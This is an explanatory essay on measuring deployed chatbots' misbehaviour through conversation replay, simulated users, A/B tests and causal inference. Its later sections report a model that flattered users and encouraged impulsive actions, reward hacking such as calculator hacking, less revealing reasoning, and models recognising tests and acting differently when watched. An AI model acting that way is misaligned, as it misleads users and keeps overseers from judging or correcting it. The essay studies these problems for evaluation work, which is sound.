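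OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on that reasoning. If the graders in the simulation relied on it too, they could have missed some cases, which would explain part of the drop.

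### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs. To test how much they could learn from public data instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated rates of misbehavior differed from real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, where guessing would be right half the time.

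For some categories, the graders normally read the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When they graded without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to see which kinds of failure are common, but probably not to check a claim that a failure rate had fallen by a third. All these results come from ChatGPT, and the WildChat conversations also came from ChatGPT users. WildChat may be less informative about another company's chatbot, and it contains nothing like a modern coding agent's session.

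### The turns that never took place

Replay produces one new response and stops, because the user's next logged message was a reply to the old model's response. The replayed message can come from any point in a conversation, including late in a long one, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the old model agreed to a questionable request at the third turn and the user asked for more at the tenth, replaying the tenth turn shows how the new model responds after that agreement, even though the conversation might never have reached that point if the new model had refused at the third turn.

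The new model can also change how often risky turns occur, as in the earlier example of a model that seemed more sympathetic. If long, distressed conversations made up 1% of turns before the release and 3% after, and the new model failed only on those turns, replaying the old log would produce an estimate one third of the real failure rate.

Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates are averages over all sampled traffic, and an average can be accurate even if the forecast for a small group of long conversations is badly wrong.

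To study how a conversation would develop, a developer needs to simulate the user, usually with another language model. OpenAI simulates users in separate tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which count a violation at any turn. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the tests help find failures but don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Simulated users who change with the model

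A simulated user may turn into a different person depending on which model it talks to, even if the experimenter gives each model the same user. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a language model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The simulated man may become a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

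Lin and colleagues call this user drift. They explain it by the way language models learn. In ordinary text, the kind of conversation a person has is a clue to what the person is like, so the model fills in missing traits to fit the conversation. The average outcome with coach a is then

Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a),

where x is the type of person. In a real randomised experiment, the mix of people doesn't depend on the coach, so P(x) takes the place of P(x | a). Suppose athletes rate every coach 3 out of 5 and other people rate every coach 4. If the simulated user becomes an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 30% with the other, the average ratings will be 3.2 and 3.7. The second coach seems better, although every type of person likes the two equally.

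To detect drift, Lin and colleagues used negative controls. After each conversation they asked the simulated user about things that the treatment should not change, such as race, citizenship and political party. They then measured how far the answers differed between the two versions of the experiment:

distance = ½ Σ_z |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|,

where z runs over the possible answers. If 60% of simulated users support a party after one version and 45% after the other, and there are only two parties, the distance is 0.15.

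The experiments tested six models in three settings. One was an opinion survey in which a leading statement came before the question. In the other two, an assistant discussed a book or a film after being told to be positive or negative about it. Most models drifted substantially, but in the film setting two of the smallest and oldest drifted very little, possibly because they are worse at inferring what a person is like from a conversation.

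Chance contributes to these distances. Even without drift, an evenly split yes-or-no trait would show an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 trials of each version, as in most of the experiments. With the five trials used for Gemini 3 Flash, the average would be about 0.25.

The researchers' remedy was to fix more of the user's traits in advance. They asked the simulated users about themselves, added some of the answers to their descriptions and reran the experiment. In several models, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift in the survey worse. Adding religion and answers to questions about the experiment's topic usually reduced it. The method worked in many cases but made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film settings.

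The estimated treatment effect also changed as the researchers added traits, then stabilized, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. But the study checks whether the two simulated populations match each other, and they could match perfectly while both respond differently from real people. Negative controls can also miss drift or falsely indicate it. Race may stay fixed while more relevant traits drift. A question about whether the user had already heard of the book was sensitive to drift, but the conversation itself might affect the answer.

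### Simulated customers and real ones

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones at the digital bank Nubank. The simulator, Snowglobe, generated both the customers' messages to an agent that handles card deliveries and the results of the agent's tool calls. The researchers had 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent.

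The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers, and 55% sent at least six messages, compared with 24%. Staff who knew the agent well correctly labelled 77 of 100 conversations as real or simulated.

Snowglobe still correctly identified the versions with the fewest and the most failures, and swapped only the middle two. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last. With only four versions, though, a random ranking would do at least as well as Snowglobe one time in six.

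Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent for managing cards. In simulated conversations, the first version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily 22.4% of the time, and the final version did so 16.0% of the time. The bank tried the new agent on real customers in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points. The net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, rose by 36.7 points.

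These are large gains, but they don't confirm the simulated improvement. The A/B test compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent, while the simulation compared two versions of the new one. The live gains therefore include the effects of everything that changed between the two products.

A later test comes closer to checking the simulator. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of the card-management agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to replace GPT-5.2. In simulation, it left fewer conversations incomplete (22.6% against 37.6%) but failed far more often at retrieving information (35.2% against 2.4%). The team reduced these retrieval failures by rewriting the prompt. In the A/B test, the share of sessions completed without a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and the net promoter score did not change significantly.

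One candidate that looked promising in simulation also did well with real customers. The bank didn't report live tests of the candidates it rejected based on the simulation, so we can't tell from the study how many of them would have done well. Because the tools were simulated too, the simulation didn't test the bank's own systems, including delays and lasting changes to accounts.

### Failures too rare to appear

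A replay can reveal a failure only if it occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues worked out a detection threshold for their preregistered prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new kinds to find. To keep the total chance of missing one to 5%, they needed the smallest rate θ for which

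P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N conversations) ≤ 0.05 ÷ 10.

With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold θ is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than 10 times in only one sample in 200. With 200,000 conversations, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, which is consistent with the prediction.

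The threshold is only as reliable as the assumption about the audit, and the evidence for that assumption is a single success. When the team ran the audit on a replay of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. According to OpenAI, this was also GPT-5.1's most frequent misaligned behaviour, so finding it was an easy test.

OpenAI got a less reassuring result with a different monitor, which it uses for coding agents. It removed the description of each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test whether the monitor would still detect that type. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the incidents it normally rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly read incidents rated 3 or 4, so they might never see many serious incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

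OpenAI says replay can measure known behaviours that occur as rarely as about once in 200,000 messages. Catastrophic failures may be much rarer. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but it would happen about 10 times a day in a product that handles 100 million conversations daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to lead to failures, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a classifier can pick out a riskiest 1% of prefixes that contains every failure. The rate within that group is 1 in 100,000, so a million replays would produce about 10 failures. Multiplying the group's rate by 0.01 gives the rate for all traffic. If half of the failures occurred in conversations that the classifier labeled harmless,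 the estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error. Oversampling also cannot find failures that arise only from abilities the old model lacked, if no one in the old log had reason to ask for them.

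## How much does a little randomisation add?

A company can replay conversations to see what another model would have written, but it has to show that model's answers to randomly chosen users to learn how they would have reacted. These experiments are expensive and disrupt people's use of the product, so companies keep them small. Jin and Syrgkanis worked out how much a company can learn from a small experiment if it can also replay conversations.

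### Text from replay, scores from the experiment

Their causal graph has five variables:

- the context x, which is everything the model reads before it answers
- the user's hidden state u, such as her tastes or how strictly she judges
- the chosen model a
- the output m
- the outcome Y, a score between 0 and 1.

The hidden state affects both which model a user chooses and how she scores the answer. The model affects the score only through the text it writes. The company has three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and replay, which can produce any model's output for any stored context.

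Suppose half of a chatbot's users are lenient and half are strict, and all of them send the same request. They approve of answers at these rates:

| Answer | Lenient users | Strict users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Long | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Model A writes a short answer 80% of the time and model B 30% of the time. Users would approve of 68% of answers if everyone used A and 63% if everyone used B. But lenient users choose B 80% of the time and strict users choose A 80% of the time, so in the log users approve of 56% of A's answers and 75% of B's.

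Replay alone does not solve this. An analyst could replay both models and score each answer by the approval that answers of that length received in the log. But two-thirds of the long answers in the log went to lenient users, so long answers have 67% approval there and short ones 65%. B would still score about one percentage point higher than A. In an experiment, lenient and strict users are equally likely to see a short answer, so short answers score 70% and long ones 60%. Weighting these scores by each model's shares of short and long answers in replay gives the correct figures of 68% for A and 63% for B.

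In general, let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment among cases with context x and output m. The theorem gives the value of model a in context x as

q(x, a) = Eₘ[r*(x, m)],

where Eₘ averages over the outputs m that model a produces in replays of x. Averaging q over all contexts gives E[Y(a)], the model's overall value. The result depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
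| --- | --- |
| 1. In the experiment, chance alone chooses the model. | Users can switch back to the model they prefer. |
| 2. Replay produces outputs as often as the live model would, and the experiment covers the same range of outputs. | The replay environment lacks a tool, or a model writes answers unlike any that users scored. |
| 3. The same kind of user gives the same output the same score in the log, in the experiment and after a release. | People judge more carefully when they know they are in a trial, or they see the model's name. |
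| 4. Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no influence on the output. | The model reads stored notes about the user that the log omits. |
| 5. The experiment's contexts have the same mix as the traffic that the company cares about. | Only free users took part. |

The proof has four steps.

1. By assumptions 1 and 4, the hidden state is unrelated to both the model and the output among experimental cases with the same context. The people who saw a particular output are therefore a fair sample of everyone who sends that request, and r* is a fair score.
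2. By assumption 3, the same score would apply if the company gave model a to everyone.
3. By assumption 2, replay shows how often model a would write each output, so averaging the scores over replayed outputs gives q(x, a).
4. By assumption 5, averaging q over the experiment's contexts gives the model's overall value.

### Why the large log is not needed

The formula doesn't use data from the log, although the log may contain thousands of times as many scores as the experiment. Adding more logged scores doesn't remove their confounding. Once the experiment and replay have identified the models' values, the log can help only by reducing chance error.

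Replay isn't even necessary for the overall comparison, because the average score of each randomised group already estimates E[Y(a)], but it makes the comparison more precise. With 100 experimental conversations per model in the example, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 6.7 points, more than the true difference of 5. If the analyst instead uses all 200 conversations to score short and long answers, and takes each model's share of short answers from replay, the standard error falls to 3.4 points. Without replay, the company would need about four times as many conversations to be that precise.

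The example is an easy case for the method because it has only two possible outputs. Real answers almost never repeat word for word, so an analyst has to train a model to predict scores from features of the text, and that model can be wrong. The theorem also covers only models that took part in the experiment. The same reasoning could extend to an unreleased model whose answers resembled ones users had already scored, but a safety team would worry most about answers unlike any in the experiment.

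### What the log adds to the estimates

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of predicting scores. Their main test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems. A language model judged each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and they simulated four types of user who weighted these qualities differently. They drew artificial logs and artificial experiments from the same stored summaries. A user's type could influence the choice of system in the logs but not in the experiments. The logs had 2,000 or 20,000 entries, and the experiments had 20 or 200.

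Each method recommended a system for each new article. Its regret is the score lost by following that recommendation instead of using the best system. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | What it takes from the log | Extra regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Scores, pooled with the experiment's; the experiment decides how much weight they get | 4.8% |
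| OBS-Only | All its scores | 7.9% |
| Grounded | A first prediction, which the experiment corrects | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Nothing | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction, and some of the data for correcting it | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | A compact description of each output, but no scores | 77.6% |

On the simpler of two scoring rules, an experiment with 200 randomised cases had an average regret of 0.0118 on its own, about the same as the 0.0120 of the best method that used a log of 20,000 cases. With only 20 randomised cases, average regret was lower with the log (0.0120) than without it (0.0140).

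These differences are small and noisy. EXP-Only ignores the log, but with 20 cases its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in the runs with the larger one. That gap is presumably due to chance, and it is larger than many of the gaps between the leading methods.

OBS-Only did nearly as well as the best method despite the confounding, probably because all four types of user wanted broadly similar things from a summary. The benchmark is therefore a mild test of the problem the theorem addresses. In a second test, with simulated scores and a known answer, CVCI did best at every level of confounding when the log had 20,000 entries and the experiment had 20. With 100 experimental cases and the same log, EXP-Only did best at five of the six levels. With 100 cases and only 2,000 log entries, methods that used the log did best. Since EXP-Only's results can't depend on the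 log, the other methods must have done slightly worse with the larger log at those five levels. This would be expected if they had learned the log's bias more precisely, though the gaps were again tiny.

A coding test showed another way the log can mislead. The outputs were proposed fixes for real software bugs, scored on whether they worked and on how small, local and focused they were. Representation-EXP scored 0.0039 higher than the best of the simpler log-based methods when the score ignored whether the fix worked, but 0.0415 lower when working fixes had full weight. Its compact description retained information about a fix's size and focus but little about whether it worked. A safety team could have the same problem if it used user ratings to learn which features of an answer matter, because the ratings might not reflect whether the answer was dangerous.

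None of these tests involved real users choosing models or taking part in an experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised trial.

### Memory, personalisation and longer conversations

The fourth assumption fits a model that answers one message and retains nothing, but many chatbots now store notes about their users. If a chatbot has noted that a user dislikes being contradicted, her hidden state influences both the answer and her rating of it. The assumption can still hold if the log includes the notes and the replay gives them to every model, because the notes are then part of the context. The same applies to custom instructions and other personal settings.

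Even complete notes may have been written by the old model, and they might be different after six months with a new one. Replay with today's notes therefore estimates the effect of switching models today, which may differ from the effect of using the new model for a long time.

Jin and Syrgkanis say that the assumption generally fails for conversations with several turns. A user's second message depends on her hidden state and on the first answer, and the model's second answer depends on that message. The text of the whole conversation therefore reflects who the user is, even after an analyst accounts for her opening message and the model.

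The experiment is still valid without replay. A company can assign each user to one model at random, let the conversations run, and compare the two groups' average outcomes. The estimate is less precise than it would be with replay, so the experiment needs more users to reach the same precision.

### Reweighting outcomes with known probabilities

A company can also use one randomised log to evaluate choices it never made, a method known as off-policy evaluation. Suppose a router has sent a random 10% of every kind of request to model B, and the company wants to know what would happen if B handled all the coding requests. Each coding request that went to B counts ten times, each one that went to A counts zero times, and all other requests count once. The general estimate is

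average outcome under the new rule ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ × P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where the two probabilities are the chances that the new and old rules would choose model aᵢ in context xᵢ. This is inverse propensity weighting with propensities that the company set itself.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method at Bing, where an advertisement had to reach a minimum score to appear in the most prominent positions. For five weeks, they multiplied these minimum scores by a random number on each results page, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. From 22 million pages, they estimated how many advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, Bing would have had with higher or lower minimums. They also cut the minimums by about 18% on a second random group of pages, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomised pages had slightly more advertisements than a third group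 without randomisation, but there was no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The team could reuse the data to answer many questions, such as what would happen if the minimums depended on the search query. Otherwise, each question would have needed its own experiment, which meant fully building the change and typically waiting a couple of months. But the estimates quickly became uncertain outside the range the random numbers had covered. Bottou and colleagues dropped the few cases with extreme weights and calculated how much dropping them could affect the answer. If the effect could be large, the company needed wider randomisation. If the remaining uncertainty came from chance, it needed more data of the same kind.

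The method needs the true probabilities. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) warns that it can go wrong when analysts estimate them from a log that omits a confounder. A company can create the same problem by ignoring information it does record. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) finds that common engineering practices, including A/B testing, can introduce confounding into recommendation systems in this way. For example, if an old router used a user's subscription type, an analyst who drops that column turns it into a hidden confounder.

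It is tempting to use the same formula to evaluate a new language model on responses that the old model wrote. The weight for each response would be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model makes each token just 5% more likely, the weight of a 200-token response is

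1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

If it makes each token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few responses would therefore determine the whole estimate. Even a million logged responses might not be enough, although the formula is correct in theory.

Randomly choosing which model answers avoids such large weights. In the router example, the largest weight is only 10. Another option is to weight by a few features of a response instead of its exact words, but this works only if those features capture everything about the response that affects the outcome.

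### Randomness that is already there

Most chatbots already randomise their answers, so the same model can respond differently to the same message. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each answer as a "micro experiment" with one participant, to estimate how a feature of the answer, such as a friendly tone, affects what the user does next.

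In an ordinary log, the type of request is a confounder. In their example, homework questions may receive more factual answers and also come from more engaged users, so factual answers could be correlated with engagement even though adding facts to relationship advice might have no effect on engagement.

Their solution is to log, for each answer, an alternative that the system could have shown and how likely that alternative was relative to the answer the user saw. A developer can get both by calling the model a second time and recording the probabilities of the two answers. The second call doubles the cost, but it can run later, on a sample of conversations. If the provider doesn't report probabilities, the developer can draw several more answers and estimate how often the model produces a friendly one.

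Suppose a model answers a particular message in a friendly tone in 80% of runs. If the user received a friendly answer, the case has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If she received an unfriendly one, the weight is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The weights stay small because they depend on the chance of a friendly answer, not on the chance of that exact text. The user's hidden traits may have influenced her message, and therefore the 80%, but they had no further influence on which answer she received, so the analyst doesn't need to record or model them. Overlap is still necessary, so messages that always receive a friendly answer contribute nothing.

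The result applies to friendly answers as this model writes them, so if those answers are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the right quantity for a company deciding whether to steer its system towards friendlier content. But the company might do that by adding a line to the system prompt, which could make the answers friendly in a different way.

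A safety team could use this approach to study refusals. If a model refuses a borderline request in 40% of runs, chance decides whether a particular user is refused. Comparing what users did after a refusal with what they did after getting help would show how a refusal changes the rest of the conversation, which replay can't show.

### Building chance into a product

The simplest deliberate method is to send a small random share of traffic to another model. To detect the fall from 2.7 to 2.2 failures per 1,000 conversations in the earlier example, an analyst needs about 155,000 graded conversations from each model. This is no fewer than a before-and-after comparison needs, but with randomisation, prompt drift and simultaneous product changes affect both groups equally. If 1% of traffic goes to the new model, the product has to handle about 15.5 million conversations for that model to receive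 155,000.

The company also has to decide what to randomise. Assigning each message separately gives the most data, but one conversation may then contain answers from both models. Assigning whole conversations shows how each model affects later turns. Assigning users is necessary to measure effects that build up over weeks, such as dependence on the product or changes in what people ask.

A holdout is a random group of users who keep the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It can reveal slow effects, and it supplies the missing "after" figures for the old version even when a release reaches everyone else on the same day. This works only as long as the company keeps the old model running.

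Randomising lines of a system prompt takes fewer conversations, because each one can provide evidence about several lines at once. If ten lines are independently switched on or off with equal probability, about half of all conversations include any given line. Finding harmful combinations takes more data, because an analyst needs about four times as many conversations to detect an interaction between two lines as to detect an effect of the same size from one line. Some combinations may also make no sense to users. If a line is meant to make answers friendlier, its random assignment can serve as an instrument for friendliness, provided the line affects the outcome only through friendliness.

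A company that plans a staged release can randomise the order in which groups of users receive the new version. Until the last stage, it can compare groups that have the new version with groups still waiting for it. Because the order is random, the company does not have to argue that the early groups resembled the later ones.

All these methods expose people to a version that may be worse. If a new model causes two more serious failures per 10,000 conversations, the 155,000 conversations in the earlier calculation would include about 31 extra failures. Replay and other tests before release can reduce this risk by ruling out clearly worse models.

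People in an A/B test often don't know they are in one. A company can ask for consent and randomise only those who agree, but the results may then hold only for volunteers.

### When users prefer the worse model

Random assignment makes a comparison fair on whatever outcome the company measures, even if that outcome is the wrong one. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

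OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its review. The company gave it to a small number of users in A/B tests and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it, and most of the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

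Users probably did like the new model, as the A/B tests indicated. But one change in the update was a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests then used the same kind of rating as a sign of quality, so they were not an independent check on a model trained partly to get good ratings.

OpenAI needed to grade a random sample of answers from each group for sycophancy, but its release process had no such evaluation. Sycophancy is often visible in the text, so replay with a suitable grader might have detected it before users saw the model.

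The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company suspects that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A holdout lasting months might show whether users tire of flattery or come to depend on it. But duration may not have been the main problem, because OpenAI recognised that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

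### When people refuse the control condition

An experiment also depends on people accepting the option they are randomly assigned. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had to redesign a study because many people would no longer do so. Its first study, in early 2025, randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

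METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much.

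More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Holding tasks back before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison for the tasks that remain, but it changes which tasks the result describes. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the total time by 20%. If the developer holds back three of those four, the experiment will measure a reduction of only about 7%.

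Dropping out after assignment is more damaging, because the two groups are no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and AI halves both times. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the finished tasks will average 4.7 hours without AI and 3 hours with it. The apparent saving is then 36%, when the true saving is 50%.

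The time spent on each task became harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't select. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce developers' selection of tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

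A chatbot company's holdout could erode in the same way. Users who notice they have the older model may take their hardest work to a competitor or stop using the product. The company should therefore compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who left, and check whether one group is losing people or difficult tasks faster than the other. It can count each departure as an outcome, but it can't see how that user's later conversations would have gone.

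## Does evidence from real use solve the problem of models recognising tests?

Part of the appeal of real conversations to safety evaluators is that models may not take them for tests. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models can often recognise a test.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it.
3. Ordinary use carries few signs of a test.
4. Ordinary use is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences.

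There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests, but the evidence that this changes what they do is mixed.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers measure this ability by showing a model a finished transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way, using 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result as an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for agent sessions. AUROC (called AUC in the headline study) is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one.

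Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of three companies' model families. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

A judge can also seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which model's conversations are used as examples of real use. When six models judged one another's real sessions, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least test-like. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings.

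Williams and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in all three conditions: real ChatGPT conversations, replays of them, and traditional tests. Some of the tests measured ability and others alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The team used three measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
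| Evaluation detection | A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalised alignment-evaluation awareness | The model's written reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | The written reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Metagaming is the broadest of these. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without believing it is in a test, and its guesses about the grading can be wrong.

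In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The detector labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. Those replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations. A replay for a new model contains an older model's replies, which might look artificial. But when GPT-5.4 responded in GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 responses, close to the rate of 2.2 in its real traffic.

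These figures support the claim that ordinary chat contains few signs of a test, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 was thinking about tests whenever it took one. The detector answers a direct question, so its success rate is closer to an upper limit on what the model notices unprompted. The detector also relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The rate at which a model mentions tests in its written reasoning is closer to a lower limit, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

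### Does recognition change what a model does?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Studies of the last step disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Knecht and colleagues inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that remarks about being tested had little effect on benchmark behaviour. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In another study, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so a search for such remarks would have missed the effect.

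Developers' reports leave the question open. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this distinction had shown only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, from the same month, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always verbalise.

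*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model as of November. A judge working from the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without better estimates, readers can't correct the audit's results for this effect.

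A fall in verbalised awareness is also hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found verbalised awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have been less likely to mention the ones it recognised. Anthropic raised the same problem about Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model verbalised less awareness than its predecessor, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from deployment without saying so.

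According to Transformer, Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, because the model showed higher rates of awareness of being tested.

### Why the gap between tests and real use is confounded

Comparing failure rates in tests and in real use doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, because the prompts may also differ in difficulty. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report harassment in 21% of responses to OpenAI's challenging prompts, but in only 63 of every 100,000 real ChatGPT responses. The test rate is about 330 times higher. Recognition is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because OpenAI chose the test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card that the test error rates don't represent average traffic.

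The setting (test or real use) can affect a model's behaviour by changing whether the model recognises a test. It can also affect behaviour by changing the prompts, users and tools. The gap in failure rates between tests and real use combines all these effects.

Matching tests with similar real situations removes some of the differences between them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real sessions of the coding agent Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

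This result is surprising because the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the outcome depends on the model's guess about what the test measures. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material.

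That explanation is plausible, but the models weren't randomly assigned their guesses. A badly worded warning might look like a planted instruction and also be easier to dismiss, even for a model that never thought about tests. The researchers acknowledge that the test cases only approximately match the real ones, so differences in the tasks could also account for some of the overall gap.

### The same request with and without signs of a test

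To separate recognition from everything else, an evaluator needs four failure rates. Suppose a model has the following ones:

| | With signs of a test | Without signs of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests from a test suite | 12% | 20% |
| Requests from ordinary use | 0.3% | 0.5% |

An ordinary comparison of tests with real use includes only the 12% failure rate in tests and the 0.5% rate in real use. The model seems to behave far worse in tests, even though signs of a test reduce its failures by 40% for both kinds of request. The harder requests in tests raise the failure rate by 19.5 percentage points and the signs lower it by 8, which leaves a gap of 11.5. Only a comparison within a row shows the effect of the signs, because the request stays the same.

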